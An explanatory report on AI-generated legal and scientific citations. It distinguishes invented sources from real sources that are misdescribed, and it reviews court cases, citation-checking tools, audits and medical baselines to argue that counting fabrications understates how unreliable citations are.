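# Measuring how AI systems misdescribe real sources, and why counting invented citations misses it

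## What is the difference between inventing a source and misdescribing one?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often cite sources for what they write, and those citations go wrong in two main ways. A model may cite a source that does not exist (fabrication), or it may cite a real source for something that is not in it (mischaracterization). Anyone with access to the right index can catch a fabrication by looking the source up, but catching a mischaracterization requires reading the source. Both errors occur in medicine, science and law, but they are unusually well documented in law because judges who find bad citations in a filing tend to write down exactly what was wrong.

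The best-known example of invented sources is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a ruling by P. Kevin Castel, a federal district judge in New York. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca answered that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline, and he asked ChatGPT for supporting cases. In Castel's words, "the chatbot complied by making them up." Schwartz and his colleague Peter LoDuca, who signed the papers, eventually conceded that six of the decisions did not exist.

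Those six made the ruling famous, but Avianca's lawyers had also complained that real cases were misdescribed. They wrote in their reply brief that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they did find "do not stand for the propositions for which they are cited." Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court rulings, lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases for *Mata*. Eight of the eighteen errors therefore concern decisions that a court really issued.

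Most of the eight are cited inside an invented opinion. When Castel ordered the lawyers to produce copies of their cases, they handed in texts that ChatGPT had written. One of these, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", had citations of its own, which Castel checked. Four are to cases that don't exist. Two give the name of a real case with a reference that leads somewhere else. Six more have the correct name and reference, but the case doesn't contain the quoted words or doesn't support the point it is cited for. *In re Rimstat*, for instance, is a decision about sanctions for lawyers' misconduct. It doesn't discuss the bankruptcy stay (the automatic freeze on lawsuits against a bankrupt company), on which Schwartz's argument depended. *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng* is a real Supreme Court case, but it doesn't contain the sentence about the Montreal Convention quoted from it in "Varghese".

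Charlotin's numbers appear to follow from these findings. The six conceded fakes and the four non-existent cases inside "Varghese" make ten fabrications. *El Al* is the false quotation, and the other five real cases plus the two with wrong references make seven misrepresentations. If that is how he counted, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is among the misrepresentations, although Castel wrote that it "does not exist as cited". The Supreme Court did decide a *Zicherman* in 1996, but on a different question, and the reference in "Varghese" leads to a case about the Miccosukee Tribe, so someone else could fairly have called it a fabrication.

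Looking up the invented cases would have easily exposed them. Schwartz knew of free websites for this and testified that he searched for "Varghese", found nothing and cited it anyway. He also testified that he had confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases through Fastcase, a legal research service. Such a check establishes that a case is real, but not whether it is relevant to the argument.

### The parts of a citation

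A lawyer who cites a case vouches for several things at once. Apurv Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, a study of whether language models can check legal citations, takes apart this one:

*Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, 217 F.R.D. 309, 322 (S.D.N.Y. 2003)

The reference follows the names of the parties. It gives volume 217 of Federal Rules Decisions, a published series of opinions (lawyers call such a series a reporter), and page 309, where this opinion begins. The brackets give the court and the year. The number 322 is a pinpoint citation, or pincite, which gives the page where the lawyer claims the support appears. The proposition is the specific claim in the brief that the lawyer cites the opinion to support. Citing *Zubulake* in this form therefore commits the lawyer to as many as six things.

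| What the lawyer vouches for | What it takes to check |
|---|---|
| The case exists | A lookup |
| The name and the reference belong to the same case | A lookup |
| The support is on the page cited | The text, with its official page numbers |
| Any quoted words appear in the opinion | The text |
| The opinion supports the proposition | The text, and a reader who understands it |
| The decision is still good law | An index of later cases, and often the later cases themselves |

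In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sorted the errors they found in real court filings into five kinds, which correspond to every row of the table except the last. They make the same distinction in their summary of the work, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, where they say that a database lookup can expose a non-existent case or a mismatched name, but that detecting the other three kinds of error requires access to the opinion.

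Their examples show the difference. A litigant in Nevada without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist. A lawyer in Pennsylvania attached the name *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* to a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. A quick search could reveal either error. But another lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real decision from 2007, for a rule that plaintiffs in defamation cases must show the precise content and origin of the words they complain of. A search for *Blackwell* leads to the right case, and only someone who reads the decision would learn that the court expressed no view on the matter.

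The distinction is less clear in practice than in the table. A failed lookup can have an innocent cause. In a brief written before lawyers had chatbots, Liu and colleagues found *Vela v. City of Houston* cited to volume 216 of its reporter instead of 276. Having the text may also not be enough to check a pincite, because free databases often leave out the official page numbers. The last row involves both lookup and interpretation. Lawyers use a citator, an index such as Shepard's or KeyCite, to see which later cases cite a decision and how they treated it, but the citator's labels reflect someone's reading of those cases and can be wrong.

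Lawyers sometimes cite a case without claiming that it supports their point. They may be recording what happened earlier in a lawsuit, or acknowledging a decision that goes against them, often with a signal such as "but see". In the court opinions and briefs that Verma sampled, a language model classified about seven in ten case citations as direct support for a proposition. Anyone counting mischaracterizations has to exclude the rest first, or they will mistake a correctly labeled opposing case for a misdescribed one.

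### A real case with a false quotation

Verma took the *Zubulake* citation from an error in a real court filing, which Charlotin had collected. The filing attributed two sentences to page 322: "Counsel must take affirmative steps to monitor compliance" and "The duty to supervise is nondelegable." A nondelegable duty is one that a person cannot pass to someone else.

The reference correctly points to Shira Scheindlin's 2003 opinion in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, at volume 217, page 309. Laura Zubulake was suing her former employer, the bank UBS, for sex discrimination, and she wanted e-mails that survived only on backup tapes and other archives. UBS estimated that restoring them would cost about $175,000. The judge had to decide whether Zubulake could have the e-mails and who should pay. On page 322, Scheindlin lists seven factors for deciding who pays, such as the cost of producing the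 material compared with the amount in dispute. Neither quoted sentence is on that page or anywhere else in the opinion.

The first quotation can be traced to *Zubulake V* (2004), a later opinion in the same lawsuit. Scheindlin wrote there that "Counsel must take affirmative steps to monitor compliance" so that all sources of relevant information would be identified and searched. The filing cuts her sentence off halfway and attributes it to an opinion she had written the year before.

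The second sentence is harder to excuse. The word "nondelegable" does not occur in the body of the 2004 opinion either, and Scheindlin's reasoning there partly conflicts with the idea. She wanted lawyers to supervise their clients actively, but she also accepted that "counsel need not supervise every step" of producing documents, and she concluded that the duty to preserve and produce them ultimately rests on the client. The analysis beside the citation in Verma's figure treats the nondelegable duty as reflecting general principles from the *Zubulake* opinions, which seems generous. Correcting the reference would fix the first sentence but not the second, which a lawyer would most want when arguing that opposing counsel had no right to leave the job to others.

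This one citation fails in three of the six respects: the words are absent, the page is wrong, and the opinion is about something else. Liu and colleagues note that their categories can overlap in this way, so a study that assigns each bad citation to one category has to choose which. A cruder automated check that searched all of Scheindlin's opinions for the first eight words would find them and might report the quotation as genuine.

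### Accurate words with a wrong description

A word-for-word quotation can also mislead. In an invented example, an appeals court rules two to one in *Harrow v. Pell* that a landlord who changes the locks without notice owes the tenant damages even if the lease has ended. The third judge writes in dissent: "A landlord may change the locks without notice once the lease has ended." A landlord's lawyer later quotes that sentence in a brief, with the correct volume and page, but presents it as the court's holding.

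In this story, *Harrow* exists, its name matches its reference, and the page number and quotation are correct. But the quoted sentence comes from the dissent, the separate opinion of a judge who lost the vote, and the court decided the opposite. Adding the word "dissenting" would have made the citation honest but much less useful to the landlord. A checker who sees only the cited page, as the models did for pinpoint citations in Verma's experiments, may be unable to tell whose opinion it belongs to.

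The lawyer got the holding wrong. The legal-writing company LawProse, in *Acknowledging dictum*, defines a holding as an appellate court's determination of a matter of law that is pivotal to its decision. Anything else in the court's opinion is dictum (plural dicta). Lower courts must follow a holding but need not follow a dictum, as the Daily Journal's *What is necessary and what is wise* explains. LawProse says a dictum can still be highly persuasive, especially from a high court, and advises lawyers never to quote one without identifying it as dictum. Presenting a dictum as a holding is a milder version of what happened to *Harrow*, because the court did write the words, though it did not decide the case on them.

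Whether a brief has presented dictum as a holding is also much easier to dispute. The layout of an opinion shows whether a sentence belongs to a dissent, but deciding whether a sentence was necessary to the result often takes judgment. Michaels, in *The Holding-Dictum Spectrum*, finds it far from clear how broadly a court can state a rule before the excess becomes dictum. Two careful lawyers could therefore disagree about whether a brief had mischaracterized an opinion. Verma uses "holding" more loosely, for the determination or rule for which someone cites a case. Under that definition, dictum that a lawyer cites as a rule would count as a holding, so this kind of error would go undetected.

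*Harrow* is also hard to check automatically. Many tools for scoring citations rely on entailment. One text entails another when the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second, or makes it plain to a reader. The dissenting judge's sentence entails the lawyer's rule about locks, since the two are word for word the same, but it does not entail that the court held that rule. A tool that compares the quoted sentence with the rule will approve the citation, but one that compares the whole opinion with the whole claim, including the word "held", might reject it.

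### Names for the error, and two measures

Researchers have not settled on a name for citing a real source wrongly. Verma calls it misrepresentation, and reports that Dahl and colleagues called such citations "misattributed" in an earlier study of legal errors. Liu and colleagues use "content misrepresentation" for a wrong account of what a court decided, and treat misquotations and wrong pages separately. Charlotin also lists false quotations separately from misrepresented cases. Other writers on legal AI prefer "misgrounding". The usual term in medicine, "quotation error", is confusing because it covers any claim that the cited article doesn't support, with or without quotation marks.

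This report uses "mischaracterization" for all cases in which someone cites a real source for something it does not say or hold, including the false quotation from *Zubulake* and the dissent in *Harrow*. A wrong page number is a borderline case. If the support is three pages further on, the lawyer has described the opinion correctly but sent the reader to the wrong place. Some studies count this as misrepresentation, so their figures partly measure a milder error than the name suggests.

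Studies of human and machine checkers mostly report recall, the share of real errors that the checker flags, and the false positive rate, the share of correct citations that it flags by mistake. Suppose a brief has 100 citations, of which 10 are wrong, and a checker flags 8 of the 10 along with 9 of the 90 correct ones. Its recall is 80% and its false positive rate is 10%. Even so, a lawyer who goes through the 17 flagged citations will find that 9 of them, more than half, are correct, and 2 wrong citations will still be in the brief.

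## What do counts of invented citations measure, and what do they leave out?

An existence check is a program that searches a database for a record matching a reference and reports whether it found one. The same search, done by hand, would have exposed "Varghese". Most published figures on invented citations come from checks of this kind.

### How an existence check works

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe CiteVerifier, a program that checks references in scientific papers. It first splits each reference into a title, authors, a year and a venue. This is hard because the references come from PDFs, where words run together and lines break in odd places. The program then searches for the title in its own store of earlier results, in DBLP (an index of computer science papers), in Google Scholar and finally on the open web. It compares the title in the reference with the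 closest title it finds, and counts the reference as valid if the two are similar enough.

A common measure of similarity starts from the Levenshtein distance, *d*, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one title into the other. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, use this formula:

similarity = 1 − *d* / (length of the longer title)

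Identical titles score 1. Both teams set the threshold at 0.9, which allows long titles to differ by a word or two. In Xu and colleagues' data, only 0.4% of the citations in published papers scored 0.9 or less, compared with about half of the citations that language models wrote.

The threshold also flags some references to real papers. Sixteen papers cite the machine-learning paper "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty" as "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift". Turning one title into the other takes 33 edits and the longer one has 78 characters, so the similarity is about 0.58 and the program flags the references. The wrong title may have come from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers.

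For this reason, a careful audit has people check what the program flags. CiteVerifier flagged 2,530 citations in published papers, and sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking them. They found that 1,301 were valid and 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were wrong: 603 were untraceable, and 136 were real papers cited with incorrect details, like AugMix.

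Other checkers also compare authors and dates, but their designers still have to decide how to classify partial matches. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, put them in a separate "unresolved" category, which included 36% to 61% of the citations from four older models. They checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were invented and 4 were real, but they couldn't determine whether the other 15 were real.

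A study with only two labels has to put this middle group under one of them, and the choice can change its headline figure a great deal. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) scored each citation out of 100 and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. By that rule, 41.7% of the citations from ten models failed. Naser also reports that 17.4% of the same citations failed with a threshold of 65. The lower figure is probably nearer the truth, because a model with web search checked 75 of the citations that scored between 65 and 79 and judged 71 of them real.

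### What the audits found

Invented references are still rare in published papers but have become more common. Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security and found at least one invalid citation in 604 of them, or 1.07%. The yearly share averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025.

Sakai and colleagues looked at 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three large conferences on language processing. Their program flagged citations in 2,950 papers, and they confirmed at least one invented citation in 295. Only 20 of those 295 papers were from 2024, and 154 were from EMNLP 2025, or 3.7% of that conference's papers. The true number may be higher, since the program checked only citations that appeared to refer to papers from these conferences or the preprint server arXiv.

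Neither team can say how many of these references came from an AI system, because authors also copy faulty entries from each other and from reference managers. Both teams count papers, so a paper with one bad reference counts the same as a paper with nine. Neither checked whether the real references supported the claims they were cited for, so a paper with forty real references, all misdescribed, would have passed both audits.

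The rates are much higher when researchers ask models to produce references from memory. Xu and colleagues had 13 models list papers in 40 areas of computer science, and half of the 331,809 usable citations were invalid. The share of invalid citations ranged from 14% for the best model, from DeepSeek, to 95% for the worst, Tencent's Hunyuan. The models did worst on recent work, with 99% of references dated 2025 invalid, compared with 28% of those dated 2000.

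Naser found the same pattern across four academic fields. At the stricter threshold, 55% of citations failed when the prompt asked for foundational papers and 74% when it asked for recent ones. Both figures are well above the overall 41.7%, probably because the overall figure also includes prompts that gave the models a list of real papers to choose from. Most of the models in the two studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

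*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested whether models can recall legal case citations without searching. It turned 1,000 recent American court opinions into questions that a lawyer might ask, and the models had to name the cases that the court had cited. One question is about a passenger in a car that New Jersey police searched without a warrant, and its answer key lists more than a dozen cases. The score, out of 100, combines the share of the model's citations that are on the court's list with the share of the list that the model named. None of the 21 models reached 7. When they scored badly on this and two similar tasks, they nearly always named specific cases instead of declining to answer.

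The main score used by Chen and colleagues measures how well a model can reproduce one court's list of citations from memory, which is a stricter test than naming cases that exist. A real and relevant case counts as wrong if the court happened not to cite it, so these results do not show that models invented over 90% of their citations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and had reviewers separate invented citations from real, possibly relevant cases in a sample of the unmatched ones.

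One of their tasks does test support. The model reads a short legal analysis and says whether a particular case can be cited for a principle. The wrong versions use a different case, chosen at random. In one example, the analysis describes a Utah ruling on deadlines in probate (the settling of a dead person's estate), and the case offered for the same principle is a Kansas case against a hospital authority. Models scored between 67 and 96 out of 100 on this task, but spotting a mismatch this obvious takes little knowledge of either opinion. A lawyer's citation of *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a defamation case, for a defamation rule it doesn't contain would be much harder to catch.

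### Checking the same citations twice

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) measured both errors on one set of citations. The models GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 answered biomedical questions that researchers have not yet settled, with access to ten search tools, including one for PubMed, the main index of medical papers. Their answers contained 4,863 citations, and only about 35 of them (0.7%) had an identifier that led nowhere.

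For the citations that led to a source, a language model then judged whether the source supported the claim. It found full support for 37.4%, partial support for 46.7% and none for 15.9%. In one case, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine had remained about 91% effective and cited the PubMed record for a study of eye disease. The efficacy figure was roughly right and the model named the correct trial in its text, so only the identifier was wrong.

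| Model | Identifiers that exist | Real citations that don't support the claim, according to GLM-5.1 | The same, according to Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 84.7% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.6 | 99.6% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 99.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| All three | 99.3% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 cite sources that don't exist at nearly the same rate. But when the cited source was real, Qwen3.6's citations were at least one and a half times as likely as DeepSeek-V4's to fail to support the claim, whichever model did the judging.

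One table caption in the paper describes GLM-5.1's existence rate as near-perfect, but the text gives it as 84.7%. The table caption seems to be wrong, because the main figure's caption calls GLM-5.1 the exception, and the margin of error around 84.7% implies about 157 citations with 24 failures, which fits the total of 35. GLM-5.1's support figures are based on only 97 citations, so they could easily be some way off.

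The support figures are also less certain than the existence figures because the judges read only titles and abstracts. A paper's results section can support a claim that its abstract doesn't mention. This may not matter much overall, since a recheck of 149 citations against the full text gave a similar failure rate, 16.1%.

The disagreement between the models and a human reader is a bigger source of doubt. A non-expert read 50 of the citations, in a sample weighted towards suspect and disputed ones, and found that 6 gave no support. GLM-5.1 had flagged 18 of the same 50, and Opus had flagged 11. The models may have been too strict, or the reader may have accepted papers that were on the right topic but didn't establish the claim. Jeong leaves the question to medical experts.

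The gap between the existence check and the support check was widest in a set of reference answers that a language model had written for the same questions. Nearly all of their PubMed identifiers were real, but about 74% of roughly 360 citations didn't support the claim they were cited for.

### How the total can stay high as inventions fall

A simple formula combines the two errors. Let *f* be the share of all citations that are invented, and *m* the share of the real ones that misdescribe their source. The total share that fail, *u*, is then:

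*u* = *f* + (1 − *f*)*m*

The formula includes the factor (1 − *f*) because only a real source can be misdescribed. With Jeong's figures, *f* is 0.7% and *m* is 15.9%, so *u* is about 16.5%. With Opus as the judge, *u* is about 11.2%. In both cases, invented citations make up only about 4% to 6% of the failures.

The formula also shows how the rate of invented citations could mislead readers. Suppose a developer cuts *f* from 20% to 1%, while *m* rises from 15% to 30%. Out of 100 citations, 20 used to be invented and 12 of the other 80 misdescribed their source, so 32 were bad. Now 1 is invented and about 30 of the other 99 misdescribe their source, so about 31 are bad. The developer can truthfully announce a twentyfold drop in invented citations, though the citations are hardly more reliable overall. Readers who look up every citation and discard the invented ones are worse off, because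 30% of the remaining citations misdescribe their source, up from 15%.

Retrieval could produce this pattern. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) explains that a system that can only cite documents it has retrieved can't invent one. But it can still attach the wrong document to a claim, which is also a concern with legal research tools that use retrieval.

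A filter that looks up each citation could have a similar effect, depending on what happens to the ones that fail. If the system deletes them, *m* doesn't change and the total falls. In the example, deleting all 20 inventions would leave 80 citations with 12 errors, so *u* would drop from 32% to 15%. The effect could occur if the system instead keeps trying until it finds a reference that exists. To reach the figures in the example, it would have to replace 19 of the 20 inventions with real sources, about 18 of which don't support the claim. That is a pessimistic assumption, and if half of the replacements were good, the total would fall to about 23%. Still, replacements might be worse than average, since a model seems most likely to invent a source when it has no real one to draw on.

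Nobody seems to have observed this trade-off in practice. Showing it would require measuring both *f* and *m* in the same system before and after a change. Jeong measured them at only one point, and the model that invented the most, GLM-5.1, also had the most unsupported claims. Access to search may not always reduce invention either. Xu and colleagues found that turning on web search made no consistent difference, but they used an outside service that may not have activated the models' full search tools.

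Some evidence suggests that an error measure can improve without the citations getting better. Chen and colleagues told three models not to guess when they were unsure of a legal citation. For one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, the share of poor answers that named specific cases fell from 100% to 63%. The model declined to answer more often, which is useful, but it still almost never named the right cases.

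### The case for counting inventions

Existence checks are still worth running because they take little enough work to cover millions of citations. Xu and colleagues processed 2.2 million and needed people for only the 2,530 that the program flagged. A support check on the same scale would mean reading 2.2 million passages alongside their sources. Asking a model whether a reference looks real is no substitute for looking it up. When the same team gave 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, the models judged 38% correctly on average, which is worse than guessing.

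The results are also fairly objective. If two people disagree about whether a paper exists, one can settle it by producing the paper. Reviewers checked 400 model-written citations that CiteVerifier had rejected and confirmed 392 of the rejections. People and models agree much less often about whether a source supports a claim, as the spot check of 50 medical citations showed. Because an invented source can't support anything, *u* can never be lower than *f*. A high invention rate is therefore enough to show that a system cites badly, though a low rate doesn't rule that out.

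Existence counts are repeatable only if the software works properly. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be found. After a reader asked about the figures, İlter rechecked the same papers in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), reading the references from the papers' source files instead of from PDFs, and found that only 13 of 9,012 (0.14%) were invented. Among other errors, the original program had included stray text after valid identifiers and then failed to find them. Jeong at first counted a reference as missing whenever a busy database refused the request, and so overestimated invention more than tenfold.

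The second audit also found references that a lookup can wrongly approve. Nine of the 13 invented references mixed real and false details, and two of these gave a real paper's correct arXiv number with an altered title and the names of people who hadn't written it. A program that checked only the number would have passed both, and İlter found that catching such references depended on someone reading the entries.

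## How often are real sources misdescribed?

Authors misdescribed real sources long before chatbots existed, and medical researchers have been counting these errors since the 1980s. In a typical study, researchers take references from published articles and read each cited source to see whether it supports the claim. The results give a human baseline for judging AI systems.

### The human baseline

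Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled 28 of these studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations (any claims with a reference attached) were wrong. They estimated that 11.9% of quotations had major errors and 11.5% had minor ones.

A major error seriously misrepresents the source. In an update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (2025), the same two researchers describe an article that said "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, although the sources it cited never mentioned the condition. A minor error gets a detail wrong without contradicting the claim. For example, one article referred to "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Researchers differ on where to draw the line between major and minor errors, and the update keeps each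 original study's classification.

The totals also include "secondary quotations", in which an author cites a review article for a finding that the review took from an earlier paper. This is poor practice, because readers who follow the reference won't find the original evidence there. But the review does contain the finding, so the author hasn't misdescribed the review. The rate of major errors is therefore more useful than the total for a comparison with AI systems.

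The update covers 46 studies and 32,074 quotations, and finds a total error rate of 16.9%, with 8.0% major and 7.8% minor errors. Nearly all of the drop from 25.4% comes from a change of denominator. Authors often cite one reference for several claims, with an average of 1.56 claims per reference. If 100 references support 156 claims and 25 of those claims are wrong, the error rate is 25% of references but only 16% of claims. Several studies had reported only the number of references, so Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of claims for 22 of them. When they did the same for the 28 studies from 2015, the old total fell to 17.0%. They found no improvement in articles published between 1984 and 2022.

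*Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) had already found the same effect in 15 studies, with 24.1 errors per 100 references but 14.5 per 100 quotations.

The newer figure could be a little low. The error rate was 12.7% in the studies where Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations, compared with 21.5% in the others. A researcher checking a list of references might record one error for a source that was misused three times, and dividing by the number of quotations would then understate the rate. The gap may also reflect other differences between the two groups of studies. Results vary widely between individual studies too, and Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study's error rate could plausibly fall anywhere from 5% to 46%.

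Some of these errors probably spread by copying. *Case study in major quotation errors* examines citations of a commentary that criticized the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale, a checklist for rating the quality of medical studies. In a sample of 96 systematic reviews that cited the commentary, 94 presented it as supporting the scale. Hardly any of the reviewers seem to have read it.

In medical papers, invented references are much rarer than major quotation errors, which affect about one quotation in 12. Researchers at Columbia University checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 that were probably fake, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. That is about one in 24,000, even after the rate rose twelvefold from 2023 to 2025. The two studies cover different years and count different things, but the gap is far too large to be explained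 by those differences.

### Legal research tools in 2024

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three commercial tools for lawyers: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. All three use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and passes them to a language model along with the user's question. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" citations. Its tool did link to real documents, but the researchers tested whether those documents supported the answers.

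The test used 202 questions, which were registered publicly beforehand. Eighty were general research questions, including some from a bar exam course. Seventy depended on the place or date, such as whether the Sixth Circuit requires employers to accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One of these asked for a case establishing that pedestrians commit theft if they absorb sunlight that would have fallen on someone's solar panels.

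The researchers first coded each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, then coded the citations in the correct answers only. They called a correct answer "misgrounded" if it cited a source that did not support it. Their example concerns whether the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

| Answer | Code | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct, grounded | Accurate |
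| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct, misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct, ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Incomplete |

Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and AI-Assisted Research on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI did about as well as Lexis+ AI by this measure, but largely because 62% of its answers were incomplete. About half of its complete answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for AI-Assisted Research and 21% for Lexis+ AI. GPT-4, which had no access to a database, had a hallucination rate of 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

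These percentages include false answers that cite nothing, so they are not rates of mischaracterization. The term "misgrounded" applies only to correct answers with the wrong source, so an answer that gets a holding backwards counts as incorrect instead. AI-Assisted Research, for example, cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the money, but the Supreme Court had held the opposite. The tool also said a court had recognized players' rights in what they create in the online game Second Life, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant company.

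Magesh and colleagues print ten errors by AI-Assisted Research, and nine of them misdescribe a real case or rule. They picked these examples as illustrations, so the nine in ten doesn't estimate how common misdescription is, but it was clearly a large part of the problem. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of the hallucinated answers from AI-Assisted Research, which often had a relevant document but misread it, while the most common cause with Lexis+ AI was a search that missed the best sources (47%).

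Two features of the test raise the rates. A single false statement makes the whole answer count as hallucinated, so longer answers have more chances to fail, and answers from AI-Assisted Research averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI. The researchers also deliberately chose hard questions, and they don't present their figures as the error rate in ordinary use.

The choice of products also caused a dispute. The first version of the study left out AI-Assisted Research, and LawNext's *Stanford will augment its study finding that AI legal research tools hallucinate* (2024) objected that it was unfair to compare Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on a much smaller library. The researchers then added AI-Assisted Research, which gave more accurate answers than Ask Practical Law AI but hallucinated nearly twice as often.

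### What later tests add

All of these tests took place between March and May 2024, and AI-Assisted Research apparently ran on GPT-4. Lexis+ AI's answers were already changing during the study. The figures therefore describe early products and are a poor guide to what lawyers use now.

Later legal tests have mostly measured errors other than misdescription. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting prompts to eight ChatGPT models released between late 2023 and late 2025, and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5 had no matching case or carried the wrong name. The share fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The team did not count real cases cited for points they don't support, so the results don't show whether misdescription changed in the same way.

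Another part of their work comes closer to measuring how often real sources are misdescribed. To build test material for citation checkers, they took 300 statements in which language models had tried to give the main holding of a case from its reference and year alone. They checked each statement against Westlaw and could confirm only 42. The team wasn't trying to estimate a rate, but the result shows how badly a model can do when it describes an opinion from memory, without the text.

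Two sources suggest that newer tools still make this kind of error, though neither gives a rate. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026), Nadia Hicks of Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records, describes a recent test of AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which a person who wrote several filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

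Medicine has better figures for systems that search the web. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues (2025) put 800 medical questions to seven models. Their program, SourceCheckup, uses a language model to split each answer into statements and compare them with the sources the answer cites. Its verdicts matched the consensus of a group of doctors about 88% of the time.

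Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of the statements had no support in the cited sources, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. For the worst of the seven models, about 90% of answers contained one. Some of the unsupported statements may have been true. Others may have been remarks that weren't presented as coming from a source, so 30% is probably higher than the rate of mischaracterization in the strict sense.

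Jeong's biomedical audit separates the two errors more cleanly, with 10.6% or 15.9% of the real citations giving no support, depending on the judge.

### What courts have recorded

Charlotin's database of court rulings held 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A case normally qualifies only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on material an AI system made up; an accusation by the other side isn't enough. In contrast, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts suspected as well as confirmed cases in Britain.

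Each of Charlotin's entries lists the errors by type. In late January 2026, when the database held 912 cases, its 50 latest rulings broke down like this:

| Type of error | Rulings that list it | Errors listed |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 47 | 92 |
| Misrepresented | 17 | 38 |
| Falsely quoted | 10 | 22 |

Many rulings list more than one type, so the middle column adds up to more than 50. A few of the errors concern statutes or exhibits rather than cases. About three in five of the errors are fabrications, and Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) also found that fabrications were the most common type in the database.

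Charlotin's database doesn't establish that AI systems invent sources more often than they misdescribe them. An error gets into the database only if someone notices it, a judge writes it down and Charlotin finds the ruling. An invented case is likely to pass the first two steps, because a simple lookup exposes it. Even when someone reads a misdescribed case and spots the error, the judge may attribute it to a careless or overeager lawyer and never mention AI.

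The 50 rulings fit this explanation. In 16 of the 17 that list misrepresentation, the court also found a fabrication, and in the other it found false quotations. Judges seem to discover misdescribed cases mostly after an invented one has made them suspicious.

In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the judge didn't determine whether the plaintiff's brief contained any made-up material. Charlotin ran the brief through PelAIkan, a reference checker he had developed, and it flagged at least two hallucinations and several misrepresentations. The entry for *Mendez* lists one fabricated case and no misrepresentations.

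A made-up example shows how far this could distort the split. Suppose a set of filings contains 100 invented cases and 300 misdescribed ones, and courts notice 60% of the invented cases and 10% of the misdescribed ones. Their rulings will record 60 invented cases and 30 misdescribed ones. Invented cases will then make up two-thirds of the recorded errors, although their true share is a quarter. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the recorded split can't be corrected for them.

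The same problem affects the trend. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. He may well be right about invented cases, but the decline doesn't show that lawyers and their software now describe real cases more accurately. If misdescribed cases are noticed mainly because they appear alongside an invented one, removing the inventions would also hide the misdescriptions. Calvert (2026) notes in *A Ceaseless Struggle* that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, remarked in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law.

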